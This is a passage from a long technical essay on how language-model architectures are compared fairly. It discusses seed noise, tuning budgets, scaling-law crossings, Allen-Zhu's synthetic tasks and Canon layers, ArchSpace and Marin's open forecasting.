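The team therefore applied a much stricter threshold, and only two improvements passed. Softpick, which ignores tokens that receive less than an average share of attention, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalisation layers, gained 0.7. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm broke down with all three seeds the team tried.

Even Softpick's success is less certain than it looks, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. In a test that allows for this, the probability of such a result by chance is 0.5%, which is above the strict threshold of 0.26% for 19 changes.

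The results from the larger models, however, suggest that the paper's title is too pessimistic. All seven promising variants that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Each variant was run only once and compared with the same single baseline run, so an unusually poor baseline result would have made all seven look better. But if noise is about the same as in the smaller models, even the smallest gain is three times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. Three of the seven include QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys before comparing them. Some researchers already used QK-Norm as standard, but it had failed the strict threshold in the smaller models, which may have rejected real improvements along with false ones.

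Training methods have similar problems. One recent proposal, pre-pretraining, adds a short training phase before the usual one. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) re-tested it in several languages, with three seeds per set-up, and concluded that it does not always help.

### Whether re-tests favour the established design

Zhao and colleagues used one recipe throughout and did not tune it for individual changes, reasoning that separate tuning would bring back the problem they wanted to remove. But people had developed recipes of this kind for the ordinary transformer, and the ResNet-50 experiment shows how much that can matter. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that good settings also depend on how long training lasts, so the best ones for a given number of tokens are not automatically the best for another.

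One result suggests that the re-test underestimated some new designs. Attention residuals, which Moonshot's researchers invented, lowered the Tencent model's score by 6.1 points at the smaller size and 6.7 at the larger. Yet Kimi K3, which Moonshot released two months later, benefits slightly from a mechanism of this kind. The idea may need a very large model, different settings or a better implementation. The re-test's implementation of another design, HyperConnections, was incomplete because the team's shared code could not accommodate part of it.

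Tuning the baseline and all 19 changes separately, with 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each, would have taken 320 runs. Even with the smaller runs, which each took about a fifth of the compute of an academic-scale run, this would have cost roughly $140,000. That expense explains why it is easier to propose rules about reporting tuning budgets than to propose equal budgets. A cheaper sign that an improvement is robust is that it persists under bad settings, as the improvement from Allen-Zhu's Canon layers did at Meta.

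Low success rates also make progress look slower than it was. Tencent's baseline already included SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which had succeeded in the earlier test, so the newer changes had to improve on a model that already had those gains. Five successful changes out of 40 can add up to a much better transformer, even if the claims in most of the 40 papers were wrong.

But the Google and Tencent tests provide little evidence about whether the transformer deserved to win out over other architectures. Nearly all the variants Google tested kept most of the transformer's structure, and Tencent excluded linear models and other alternatives from the start. In vision, researchers did retrain a rival architecture with modern methods and a large budget, and it caught up with transformers.

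## What small experiments can reveal about large models

Tuning designs equally makes a comparison between them fair at the size tested. But companies train models with thousands of times as much compute as a university experiment uses, and the ranking of designs may change with size.

### When two curves cross

Part of a language model's loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose that above this part, the losses of designs A and B follow these scaling laws, where *C* is the training compute in FLOP:

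$$L_A = 2.0\,(C/10^{18})^{-0.05}, \qquad L_B = 2.1\,(C/10^{18})^{-0.06}$$

B starts out worse but improves faster.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.000 | 2.100 | A |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.783 | 1.829 | A |
| 10²⁰ | 1.589 | 1.593 | A, barely |
| 10²¹ | 1.416 | 1.387 | B |
| 10²⁴ | 1.002 | 0.917 | B |

The scaling curves for architectures A and B cross where $(C/10^{18})^{0.01} = 1.05$, at about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, A would need about six times as much compute to match B. A group limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP will recommend A in good faith. Running more seeds would only make the group more confident, because A is better at that compute budget.

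An academic-scale run is just past the crossing, but it would not easily settle the question. If the irreducible loss is 1.9, the total losses at that scale are 3.33 and 3.31, a difference of 0.8%. Wang and colleagues got a larger difference by changing only the learning rate and batch size of a single design.

Training at several sizes helps because the group would see A's lead shrink from 5% at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 2.6% at 10¹⁹. Predicting the compute at which the lead disappears is much harder. If the group estimates B's exponent as 0.055 instead of 0.060, the predicted crossing moves to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, more than a hundred times too high. When the measurements span only a factor of ten in compute, an error of just over 1% in one measured loss is enough to cause this mistake.

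### Rankings that changed with size

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues looked for such changes in real models. At Google, they trained more than 100 models of about ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Until then, most papers had tested a new design at one or two sizes and assumed the result would hold at others. The table compares the pretraining loss of seven designs with that of an ordinary transformer in the same size class.

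| Design | Smallest size | Largest size tested |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer | 0.02 better | 0.06 worse |
| Dynamic convolutions | 0.01 better | 0.21 worse |
| Transformer with gated layers | 0.12 better | Equal |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 0.10 better | 0.04 better |
| Lightweight convolutions | 0.03 worse | 0.26 worse |
| Universal Transformer | 0.26 worse | 0.06 worse |
| Performer | 0.41 worse | 0.55 worse |

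Dynamic convolutions looked as good as the transformer at the smallest size but were far behind at the largest. The Universal Transformer started behind and closed most of the gap as it grew, with fewer than half as many parameters as the transformer in its class. The Performer, a linear model that had done well on parts of Long Range Arena, improved little with size. Its loss fell by 2.7% between 224 million and 739 million parameters, compared with 8.4% for the transformer.

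Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little here, because the team trained all the designs with the same optimiser and schedule, without tuning them separately. The size classes also match only roughly, and the largest mixture-of-softmaxes model used about 75% more arithmetic than the largest ordinary transformer, which could account for its remaining lead. But the convolutional designs fell behind by more than seed noise can explain.

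Tay and colleagues advised caution about spending a large training budget on a design that drastically changes attention. They thought the risk of doing so might explain why the largest language models of the time stayed close to the original transformer. This is a sensible reason for any one company to follow the others, but if every company reasons this way, nobody finds out which unusual designs would have improved with size as the Universal Transformer did.

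### The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

One design can also beat another at every realistic size, but by a margin that varies greatly with size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT team led by Hans Gundlach trained LSTMs and modern transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a curve through the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers.

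LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an old type of GPU, so a university group could have found that transformers were better and that their advantage was growing. If the fitted curves also hold for smaller models, LSTMs would do better only below about 10¹³ FLOP, which a modern GPU can perform in a fraction of a second.

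How large the lead becomes is much less certain from the experiments. Gundlach's team extrapolated a 77-fold lead at 2017 compute levels and a 352-fold lead at 2023 levels even for an early kind of transformer. The team estimated that all the improvements it studied, including this one, made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023, but that total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when the team changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction.

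The setup may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Its training signal went back only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens of each passage. The team tried to be fair in other ways, for example by dropping a standard LSTM technique that turned out to raise the loss. But they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they accept that a thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, so some of the measured difference may come from that work.

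Smaller changes, by contrast, hardly moved the exponent. It went from 0.093 to 0.089 when the team undid four improvements that transformers have gained since 2017, including SwiGLU and rotary position embedding. Improvements like these save roughly the same proportion of compute at any size, so a group with a few GPUs can judge them about as well as a company can.

These results make it hard to divide the credit for progress between insight and scale. The transformer reduced the compute needed for training by perhaps seven-eighths for a group with few resources, and may have reduced it by more than 99% for the largest companies. Both needed the idea, but the companies had far more to gain from it. The team also points out that some designs might perform worse than their rivals at small sizes but better at large ones. Researchers without a large budget would have no reason to pursue such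 a design.

### Artificial tasks as a cheap test

One way around this problem is to keep the models small and make the test more sensitive. A small model trained on ordinary text learns so little of the harder skills that researchers can't use them to compare designs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks only models trained with a lot of compute do better than chance. In Part 4.1 of his series, Allen-Zhu therefore devised five artificial tasks and trained models from scratch on each.

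| Task | What the model has to do | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Read a shuffled list of links from one item to the next, then name the item *k* steps after a given one | Depth of reasoning |
| Brevo | Read a list of dependencies, then name everything that one item depends on, in a valid order | Breadth of reasoning |
| Capo | Memorise up to two million invented biographies after seeing each 100 times | Storing knowledge |
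| Mano | Do nested arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 22 | Using stored knowledge |
| Lano | Write sentences in an artificial grammar with ambiguous symbols | Hierarchical structure |

He wanted tasks that resemble useful skills and need many layers. The models have to answer without writing down intermediate steps, because written steps would let a model with few layers solve these tasks. He avoided tests on inputs longer than those in training because their results vary too much from seed to seed.

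For most of the tasks, he tried each design at four sizes and three levels of difficulty. One run takes between 10 and 128 GPU-hours and costs roughly $15 to $400. The designs' scores are often very far apart, with one getting 90% of the answers right and another 5%.

Canon layers came out of these experiments. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, and the model should predict "B". A transformer usually needs two attention layers for this, one to copy the first "A" into the position of its neighbour "B" and another to find that position later. A Canon layer does the copying much more cheaply:

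$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token *t*, the *w*s are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The full version adds four such layers to each block of the network, one before and one inside the attention layer, and one before and one inside the layer that transforms each token separately. This adds about 0.5% more parameters to the small models and less than 0.2% to those with a billion or more.

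On one version of Depo, ordinary transformers got almost no four-step questions right, while those with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step questions right. Allen-Zhu thinks Canon layers speed up learning rather than add a new ability, so an ordinary transformer might reach the same accuracy with much more training. In some tests, both versions learned one-step questions equally fast and differed only on longer chains.

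Canon layers also changed the ranking of linear models. The simplest one he tested, gated linear attention (GLA), lets its memory fade and adds new content without overwriting anything:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

GLA was the weakest design without Canon layers, but with them it matched or beat Mamba2. Mamba2 already contains a small convolution that has some of the same effect as Canon layers, and when Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba2 fell to GLA's original level. Researchers who compared the two designs as published could easily have credited Mamba2's memory rule with a gain that came from the convolution.

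When he trained the main designs at academic scale on ordinary text, most of the differences between them were too small to distinguish from seed noise, which reached 9 points on one retrieval test. Linear models were still worse than transformers at finding facts in a passage, and GLA still did poorly without any convolution. But a university group that tested Canon layers in an ordinary transformer at this scale would probably have seen no benefit and dropped them.

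### Sixty-four large runs

Allen-Zhu used the large runs at Meta, described in Part 4.2, to test whether the results from the small tasks held for larger models. The 64 models included 16 transformers and 48 linear models, with and without Canon layers. He trained each configuration at two or three learning rates. One run of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 40,000 GPU-hours, the basis for his figure of $100,000.

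At that size, the transformer with Canon layers needed 28% fewer tokens to reach the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The saving was 32% at 3 billion parameters and 25% at 1.3 billion. He based these figures on the whole course of training, because MMLU scores can move by two or three points from one checkpoint to the next. With his original code, each training step took about 13% longer, so the saving in time was closer to 20%. Newer code has cut the extra time per step to 2–3%.

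He gave each linear model the same number of parameters and the same amount of memory. He also improved GLA and Gated DeltaNet by shrinking a large component they share. The table gives their average scores on 13 benchmarks.

| Parameters | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | GLA with Canon layers | Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
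| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

Gated DeltaNet leads at every size without Canon layers, but adding them makes the two designs practically level, and their losses nearly coincide late in training. Allen-Zhu suspects that Gated DeltaNet's rule for overwriting memory mainly makes the last few tokens easier to retrieve, which a Canon layer does directly.

If Allen-Zhu is right, Alibaba and Moonshot may have adopted a more complicated design than they needed. That would be a small example of herding, since a published advantage over a weak version of GLA would have been enough to make people stop considering GLA. But Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters, and Allen-Zhu tested pure linear models, whereas the companies use Gated DeltaNet in hybrids. Moonshot's version also has a finer-grained gate. Allen-Zhu's results are a good reason to test GLA with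 Canon layers in a hybrid, but they don't show that it would do as well there.

### What the benchmark scores missed

With Canon layers, both linear designs also beat the transformers on the 13 benchmarks at every size. A company that relied on those scores might reasonably have stopped using attention. Allen-Zhu then gave the models a simpler test, in which he scattered the birth years of five people through unrelated Wikipedia text and asked for the first person's year. A model that guessed among the five would be right 20% of the time.

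| Unrelated tokens | Transformers with 8 billion parameters | Linear models with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 95–98% |
| 2,000 | Over 97% | At most 68% |
| 4,000 | 95% with Canon layers | At most 50% |

At this size the failures over 500 tokens are fairly rare, though a model that forgets a plainly stated fact within about a page is still unreliable. At 1.3 billion parameters, the worst linear model got only 72.5% right over the same distance. Over 2,000 tokens, even the best large linear model got about a third of the answers wrong. Linear models' memories have far more room than five names and dates require, so Allen-Zhu thinks the models are slow to learn what to keep.

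The usual retrieval tests had not revealed this weakness, because the model has to find something conspicuous, such as a "magic number" in the middle of an essay. On one such test, his largest Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet models scored 100% with inputs of 8,000 tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet had done much better than Mamba2 on the passkey test, but that test is similar, so it is poor evidence of how well either design remembers ordinary facts.

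More compute made the benefit of Canon layers visible on standard benchmarks, but linear models still scored higher on those benchmarks than transformers that were much better at retrieval. MiniMax's hybrids had also looked better on benchmarks than they turned out to be.

Allen-Zhu could not rank the designs on two-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine two facts, even from the largest runs. He gave the birth years of three people and then three statements like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". When he asked for Bob's year, nearly every model scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when he added 500 tokens of unrelated text. None of the several kinds of hybrid he tried solved the problem reliably.

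His small tasks show clear differences between the designs on the same skill. On a version of Depo, a transformer with Canon layers soon answered almost perfectly, while linear models with Canon layers had trouble reaching 99% accuracy even for one or two steps. Each of these runs costs between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as a large one. If the results carry over to large models, a university group can find out which design learns to reason faster without paying for large training runs.

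### How far to trust the artificial tasks

Results from the large runs matched those from the small tasks in nearly every possible comparison. Canon layers helped transformers. They also helped GLA more than Gated DeltaNet, and Gated DeltaNet more than Mamba2. Linear models were poor at retrieval in both settings. The agreement is impressive because the large models learned from ordinary web text, which has little in common with Depo or Brevo.

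But nobody has been able to check the small tasks against large models on two-hop reasoning, where a small-scale test would be most useful, because the large models learned too little of the skill to confirm or contradict the ranking. It would take larger runs than Allen-Zhu's to find out whether a model that learns Depo quickly is also quicker to learn multi-step reasoning from ordinary text.

There is also no record of how often the small tasks mislead. To estimate that, someone would have to rank a varied set of designs on the tasks, publish the ranking, and then train all of the designs at scale. Allen-Zhu came close with Canon layers in transformers. He published the small-scale results in May 2025 and released the large transformers that July. He added Gated DeltaNet to the small experiments only in a later version of the paper, so those results are less clearly a prediction.

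One person invented the tasks and the Canon layers, improved the linear models, ran the experiments and wrote both papers. He may have unintentionally favoured his own design, since a task with related tokens side by side suits a layer that mixes neighbouring tokens. In the harder version of Depo, he partly guarded against this by making each link 10 to 14 tokens long, while a Canon layer covers only four. Other people can add their own tasks, and a design would be more convincing if it won on tasks written by its critics.

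The large runs have weaknesses too. Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate but did not repeat runs with new seeds. In all eight matched pairs of transformers, the one with Canon layers had the higher average across 13 benchmarks. If the pairs were independent, this would happen by luck once in 256 times, but they shared a seed and, at each size and token budget, the order of the data. The transformers with Canon layers also used rotary position embedding on only a quarter of each attention head, so some of the gain may come from that change. The large runs had more and better text than the academic-scale ones, so he can't tell whether the quantity or the quality made the benefit visible.

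Few people could repeat the work. Meta allowed him to release the 16 transformers but not the 48 linear models, and retraining those would cost about $2.3 million at the prices he gives. He also used about a million GPU-hours to develop the comparison and the improved linear models, nearly as many as the 64 final runs took. Two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, have since used similar short convolutions. This gives the idea some outside support, though adoption is weaker evidence than an independent test.

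### Getting more out of small models

Small experiments on ordinary text may also be more useful than Allen-Zhu suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers distrust such experiments mainly because small models aren't tuned enough. The team fitted scaling laws to transformers with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings per model size, the results showed no regular pattern. A pattern was clear with 64 combinations, and the fitted law was accurate with 256.

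Small models need more tuning attempts than large ones because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. A design can therefore win a comparison between small models just because it is easier to tune. Trying many settings is practical, though, because a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU.

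As a trial, Lourie and colleagues examined where to put a transformer's normalisation layers. The 2017 design put them after each attention or feed-forward step, and later models put them before it. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on the later arrangement. The team reached the same answer with more than 1,500 small runs, which together used about as much compute as five runs of a one-billion-parameter model.

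However, the team knew the right answer before they started, and their evidence was less clear than their conclusion. The later arrangement was easier to tune and did better over the range of sizes they tested. When they assumed that each arrangement had its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed, putting the 2017 arrangement ahead at some larger size. When they assumed that both had the same irreducible loss, the later arrangement stayed ahead. The small runs could not show which assumption was correct, and the team chose the later arrangement partly because the other was so hard to tune.

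Fitted laws are more reliable when extrapolated only a little beyond the test runs. Wang and colleagues predicted the loss of models trained with up to ten times the compute of their largest test, with an average error of 0.32%, accurate enough to detect a difference of 1%. Lourie and colleagues warn that errors grow quickly beyond that, and a leading company's final run may use thousands of times as much compute as a university's largest test.

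Their method also assumes that two models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. This held for the two arrangements of normalisation layers on the few tasks they tried, but it fails for some designs that differ more. In the experiments by Tay and colleagues, an ordinary transformer, a Funnel Transformer (which shortens the input as it passes through the layers) and an MLP-Mixer (which has no attention in the part that reads the input) all reached a pretraining loss of 1.61. After further training on the SuperGLUE language-understanding tasks, they scored 78.3, 68.0 and 58.9 respectively. Allen-Zhu's largest linear models likewise predicted Wikipedia text better than the ordinary transformer but were worse at finding a birth year.

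Loss is therefore a reasonable guide for comparing two versions of a transformer. A group that compares attention with a fixed-size memory should also test retrieval. This doesn't require a larger model, because Allen-Zhu could already see the retrieval gap at academic scale.

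## Proposed changes to how architectures are compared

Researchers have suggested many ways to make architecture comparisons fairer or to let groups with little compute take part. The easiest is to report how much work went into each result. More ambitious proposals would change who checks an experiment and what counts as a success.

### Reporting the tuning behind a score

A best score means little unless readers know how many attempts it took. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers report a curve: the score to expect from the best of one trial, the best of two, and so on. If someone has tried *N* random settings and sorted the scores from $v_1$ (the lowest) to $v_N$, the expected best of *n* trials is

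$$E_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

Suppose design A scored 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 in five trials, and design B scored 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80.

| Trials | Expected best score of A | Expected best score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 77.9 |

Architecture A is the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, but architecture B is better for anyone who can run more. Dodge's team found a real example among programs that judge the sentiment of film reviews. A simple statistical method did better than a convolutional network with up to about ten trials, and worse with more.

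Drawing the curve takes almost no extra work, because researchers can use trials they have already run. But the curve counts only the final search and leaves out earlier work on the design. An inventor who has worked on a design for months knows roughly which settings suit it and can search a narrow range, so the design looks easy to tune.

Researchers who repeat an experiment often change only the random seed, but results also depend on which examples land in the test set and on chance in the tuning. An ideal comparison would repeat everything, including the tuning, but hardly anyone has enough compute for that. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning once and then varying everything else together comes closer to the ideal than varying only the seed, and uses 1/51 of the ideal's compute.

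They also suggested calling a new design better only if it wins at least 75% of paired runs. To detect such a lead with a 5% risk of error in either direction, a researcher needs

$$N = \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(0.75 - 0.5)}\right)^2 \approx 29 \text{ pairs}$$

Those 58 runs would cost nearly $120,000 at academic scale. The rule is practical for small models, but it would stop most universities from publishing anything about larger ones.

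Conferences have turned some of these recommendations into checklists. The machine learning conference NeurIPS asks authors how they chose their settings, whether they give error bars, how much compute each experiment took, and whether the whole project, including failed experiments, took more. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the 2025 instructions listed the compute needed for extra runs as an example of a good reason. Checklists also depend on accurate answers, and in nearly half of the papers that Hao and colleagues could check, the authors had used more GPUs than they stated. Even accurate reporting does not reduce the inequality between a group that did one run and a rival that did twenty.

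### ArchSpace step by step

Wang and colleagues built *ArchSpace* so that others can examine an architecture test from the planning stage. A contributor first posts a public proposal that states the change, the reason for it, the baseline and the test method. Others can point out an unfair comparison before anyone spends computing power on it. The contributor then runs the tests and submits the code, settings, training logs and trained models, along with failed trials and the reasons for the chosen settings. Reviewers from the community check whether the code matches the proposal and whether the results support the conclusion. A design that passes joins the public record and can become a baseline for later proposals.

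In the first phase, the contributor trains models at the five small compute budgets. She can use all the baseline's settings, search only for the best model size, or tune the learning rate and batch size as well. In the second phase, a one-billion-parameter model is trained on 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion in much longer passages.

The table shows how long this would take a group with four H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 40% of its peak speed.

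| Test | Compute (FLOP) | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, borrowed sizes and settings | 1.44 × 10²⁰ | 1 day |
| First phase, four to six sizes per budget | 5.8–8.6 × 10²⁰ | 4–6 days |
| First phase, fully tuned | 0.9–1.4 × 10²² | 10–14 weeks |
| Second phase, one run | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 11 days |
| Second phase, with the search done for the Qwen3.5 baseline | 1.6 × 10²² | 4 months |

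A university group can therefore get a first answer in a day and a fairly serious one in two weeks. It doesn't have to train the baseline either, because Wang and colleagues have already done so for Qwen3.5 and OLMo3.

But the one-day test is reliable only for a design that resembles its baseline, because the borrowed settings are unlikely to suit other designs. A very different design needs the full search, which takes months. If the design also lacks fast GPU code and runs at a tenth of the assumed speed, even the one-day test takes ten days. *ArchSpace* makes a small change to a hybrid much faster to test than a new kind of network, so it could draw more people into making small changes.

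### How accurate the predictions are

*ArchSpace* relies on a scaling law to predict how a design would do with more compute. For each baseline, the team fitted the lowest achievable loss as

$$L^* = E + \left(\frac{a}{M^{p}} + \frac{b}{D^{q}}\right)^{r}$$

where *M* is the training compute per token, *D* is the number of tokens, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the data. A widely used older formula fixes the outer exponent *r* at 1. When the team let it vary, the average error on the best Qwen3.5 runs fell from 0.48% to 0.13%.

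They then trained four larger models to test the predictions.

| Baseline | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.18% too high |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.31% too high |
| OLMo3 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.30% too low |
| OLMo3 | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.49% too low |

Every prediction was within 0.5%, which is impressive for a single design, but the errors for the two designs went in opposite directions. Comparing the designs with these predictions would therefore have overrated OLMo3 relative to the other design by roughly 0.5–0.8%, and many architectural improvements are no larger than that.

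The best learning rate was much harder to predict. The formula missed it by an average of 35% for Qwen3.5 and 23% for OLMo3. Near the optimum this hardly matters. If the batch size is right, a learning rate of η instead of the best value η* raises the loss by

$$\Delta L = 2h\left[\cosh\!\left(\ln\frac{\eta}{\eta^*}\right) - 1\right]$$

where *h* is another fitted quantity. At the five budgets, a learning rate 35% too high costs less than 0.1% of the loss.

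The formula failed more seriously in the second phase, where the Qwen3.5 model trained on about 130 tokens per parameter instead of about ten. It predicted that the best learning rate would be roughly 0.0008 and that 0.003 would be about 0.5% worse, but 0.003 was 1% better. A contributor who trusted the formula would have lost as much as a good architectural change gains. Runs with lower learning rates looked better for most of training and fell behind only at the end, when the learning rate drops, so comparing unfinished runs can favour the wrong settings.

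The best learning rate also depended on the measure, with 0.003 giving the lowest loss and 0.004 the highest average task score. I wouldn't call that a real conflict, though, since the average scores were 27.9 and 28.0, and on most multiple-choice questions the models were hardly better than guessing.

Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of a small open model, likewise warns that accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, so tests at this size must rely mostly on loss. The disagreement was clearer after training on longer passages, when RULER, a set of artificial long-input tasks, favoured a learning rate of 0.001 and HELMET, which covers more practical uses, favoured 0.0015.

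The OLMo3 baseline may also be poorly tuned. Wang and colleagues tuned the second phase for Qwen3.5 and reused the settings for OLMo3. The scaling laws predicted that OLMo3's loss would be 1% higher than Qwen3.5's, but it was 2% higher. OLMo3 used about 16% less compute, which explains some of the gap, but the reused settings may also have raised its loss. A contributor who carefully tunes a new design and compares it with this baseline would be making the kind of unequal comparison that *ArchSpace* is meant to prevent.

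### A laboratory that publishes its predictions

The Marin project shares nearly all its work, including its discussions, code, data sources and failed experiments. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), it began at Stanford University in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now does most of the development. Before a large training run, the team publishes the loss it expects, so everyone can see if the prediction fails and nobody can quietly change the standard of success afterwards.

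Marin's models have grown quickly. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes the early ones, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) covers most of the later ones.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Marin 8B (May 2025) | Beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 benchmarks |
| Delphi, a series of models trained with up to 10²³ FLOP | Scaling laws predicted models 300 times larger to within 0.2% |
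| A mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters | Came within 1% of the loss announced in advance |
| Snowball, with 67 billion parameters (October 2026) | Nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size |
| Marin 535B-A23B (November 2026) | Finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens |

The figure for Snowball comes from the team itself, in *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026). Snowball also beat Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model on the benchmarks the team had used to launch that model, with a tenth of the training compute. In theory, the 129-billion-parameter model should have trained 6.7 times as efficiently as the Delphi recipe, but on Google's TPU v4 chips it trained 3.6 times as efficiently. A comparison in FLOP alone would have overstated the gain by almost a factor of two.

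The largest model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule, the same amount of compute as 3,200 academic-scale runs. This is far more than a university group could afford, though the chips OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025 could have completed the training in a few hours.

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains the experiments and judgement calls behind the model's design. Companies seldom publish this kind of account. The model is a transformer in which three of every four layers attend only to nearby tokens, and it has short convolutions like Allen-Zhu's Canon layers. It has no recurrent layers. Readers who disagree with these choices can at least see the reasons for them.

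An accurate forecast shows that the team understands how its own design scales, but not that another design would have done worse, because nobody trains a second model of this size for comparison. The 1% error on the 129-billion-parameter model is also as large as many of the differences between rival designs.

Marin's independence has limits too. Google provided the TPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the compute for the largest run to the foundation of NVIDIA head Jen-Hsun Huang and his wife Lori. There is no sign that the donors influenced the architecture. But a laboratory that depends on gifts can test only what fits the chips it receives, and may not get a second gift to try a riskier design.

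The records are useful even to people who never train a large model. Marin's published comparison of ten optimisers found that the gains in training speed were much smaller than the optimisers' inventors had claimed. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) used Marin's public training records to test whether language models can forecast a run's loss from its early stages. One of its examples notes that the record had no link to a readable description of the training data, so even very open records can take some effort to use.

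### Judging an idea by the pattern it predicts

In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez of York University in Canada argues that reviewers reward complicated systems and large experiments even when a small experiment would answer the question better. His proposal, Ideas First, would have researchers state an idea about how models work, derive a pattern, or "signature", that should appear if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it.

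In his hypothetical example, analysis of a single attention layer suggests that longer inputs should keep a model closer to their topic. If so, generated text should become more similar to the prompt as the prompt gets longer. A researcher could test this without a large cluster, using 200 private documents, prompts of 10 to 200 tokens and a few older open models. A simple recurrent network would serve as a control, since it has no attention and shouldn't show the pattern.

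The approach suits some questions about architecture. If new text crowds older facts out of a fixed-size memory, recall should get worse as unrelated text accumulates, and a larger memory should slow the decline. A transformer should be much less affected. Allen-Zhu's birth-year test showed this difference, which had not appeared on the standard benchmarks.

The most serious objection Diaz-Rodriguez answers is that tailored experiments are easier to bend towards a preferred story than a public benchmark. He replies that precise predictions and controls can make such experiments just as rigorous. His answer is only partly convincing, because he also accepts rough patterns with some exceptions, and a determined researcher can find a rough pattern in a lot of data. Publishing the prediction before the experiment, as Marin does with its losses, would help considerably.

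Others say that inequality is a problem for funders and shouldn't affect standards of evidence. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks the two are hard to separate, because a standard that only rich laboratories can meet keeps good ideas out. He also criticizes demands for extensive reproducibility checks, which he says put researchers in poorer countries and teaching-focused institutions at a disadvantage. But small experiments take the least computing to repeat, so his proposal could make such checks easier. Repeating a ten-minute training run 29 times takes less than five hours, so there is little reason to skip it.

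He also considers the view that machine learning is closer to engineering, so methods should be judged by how well they work in use. He replies that lasting progress requires an understanding of mechanisms. For architecture, the engineering view has some merit. A signature can show that a mechanism operates, but a company still has to know whether the design saves money at its own scale. One design can be much better than another even when both behave as their inventors predicted.

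The evidence for the proposal is thin. Diaz-Rodriguez describes three well-known lines of research that fit his scheme, but he chose them because they succeeded. A conference could test the proposal by asking some reviewers to use his criteria and others the usual ones, then checking years later which group had picked the more useful papers.

### What happened when agents ran 10,000 experiments

AI agents can now propose designs, write code and run tests with little supervision. This could help small groups, which often lack specialist programmers. It could also make access to GPUs matter more, since an agent can propose experiments much faster than most groups can run them.

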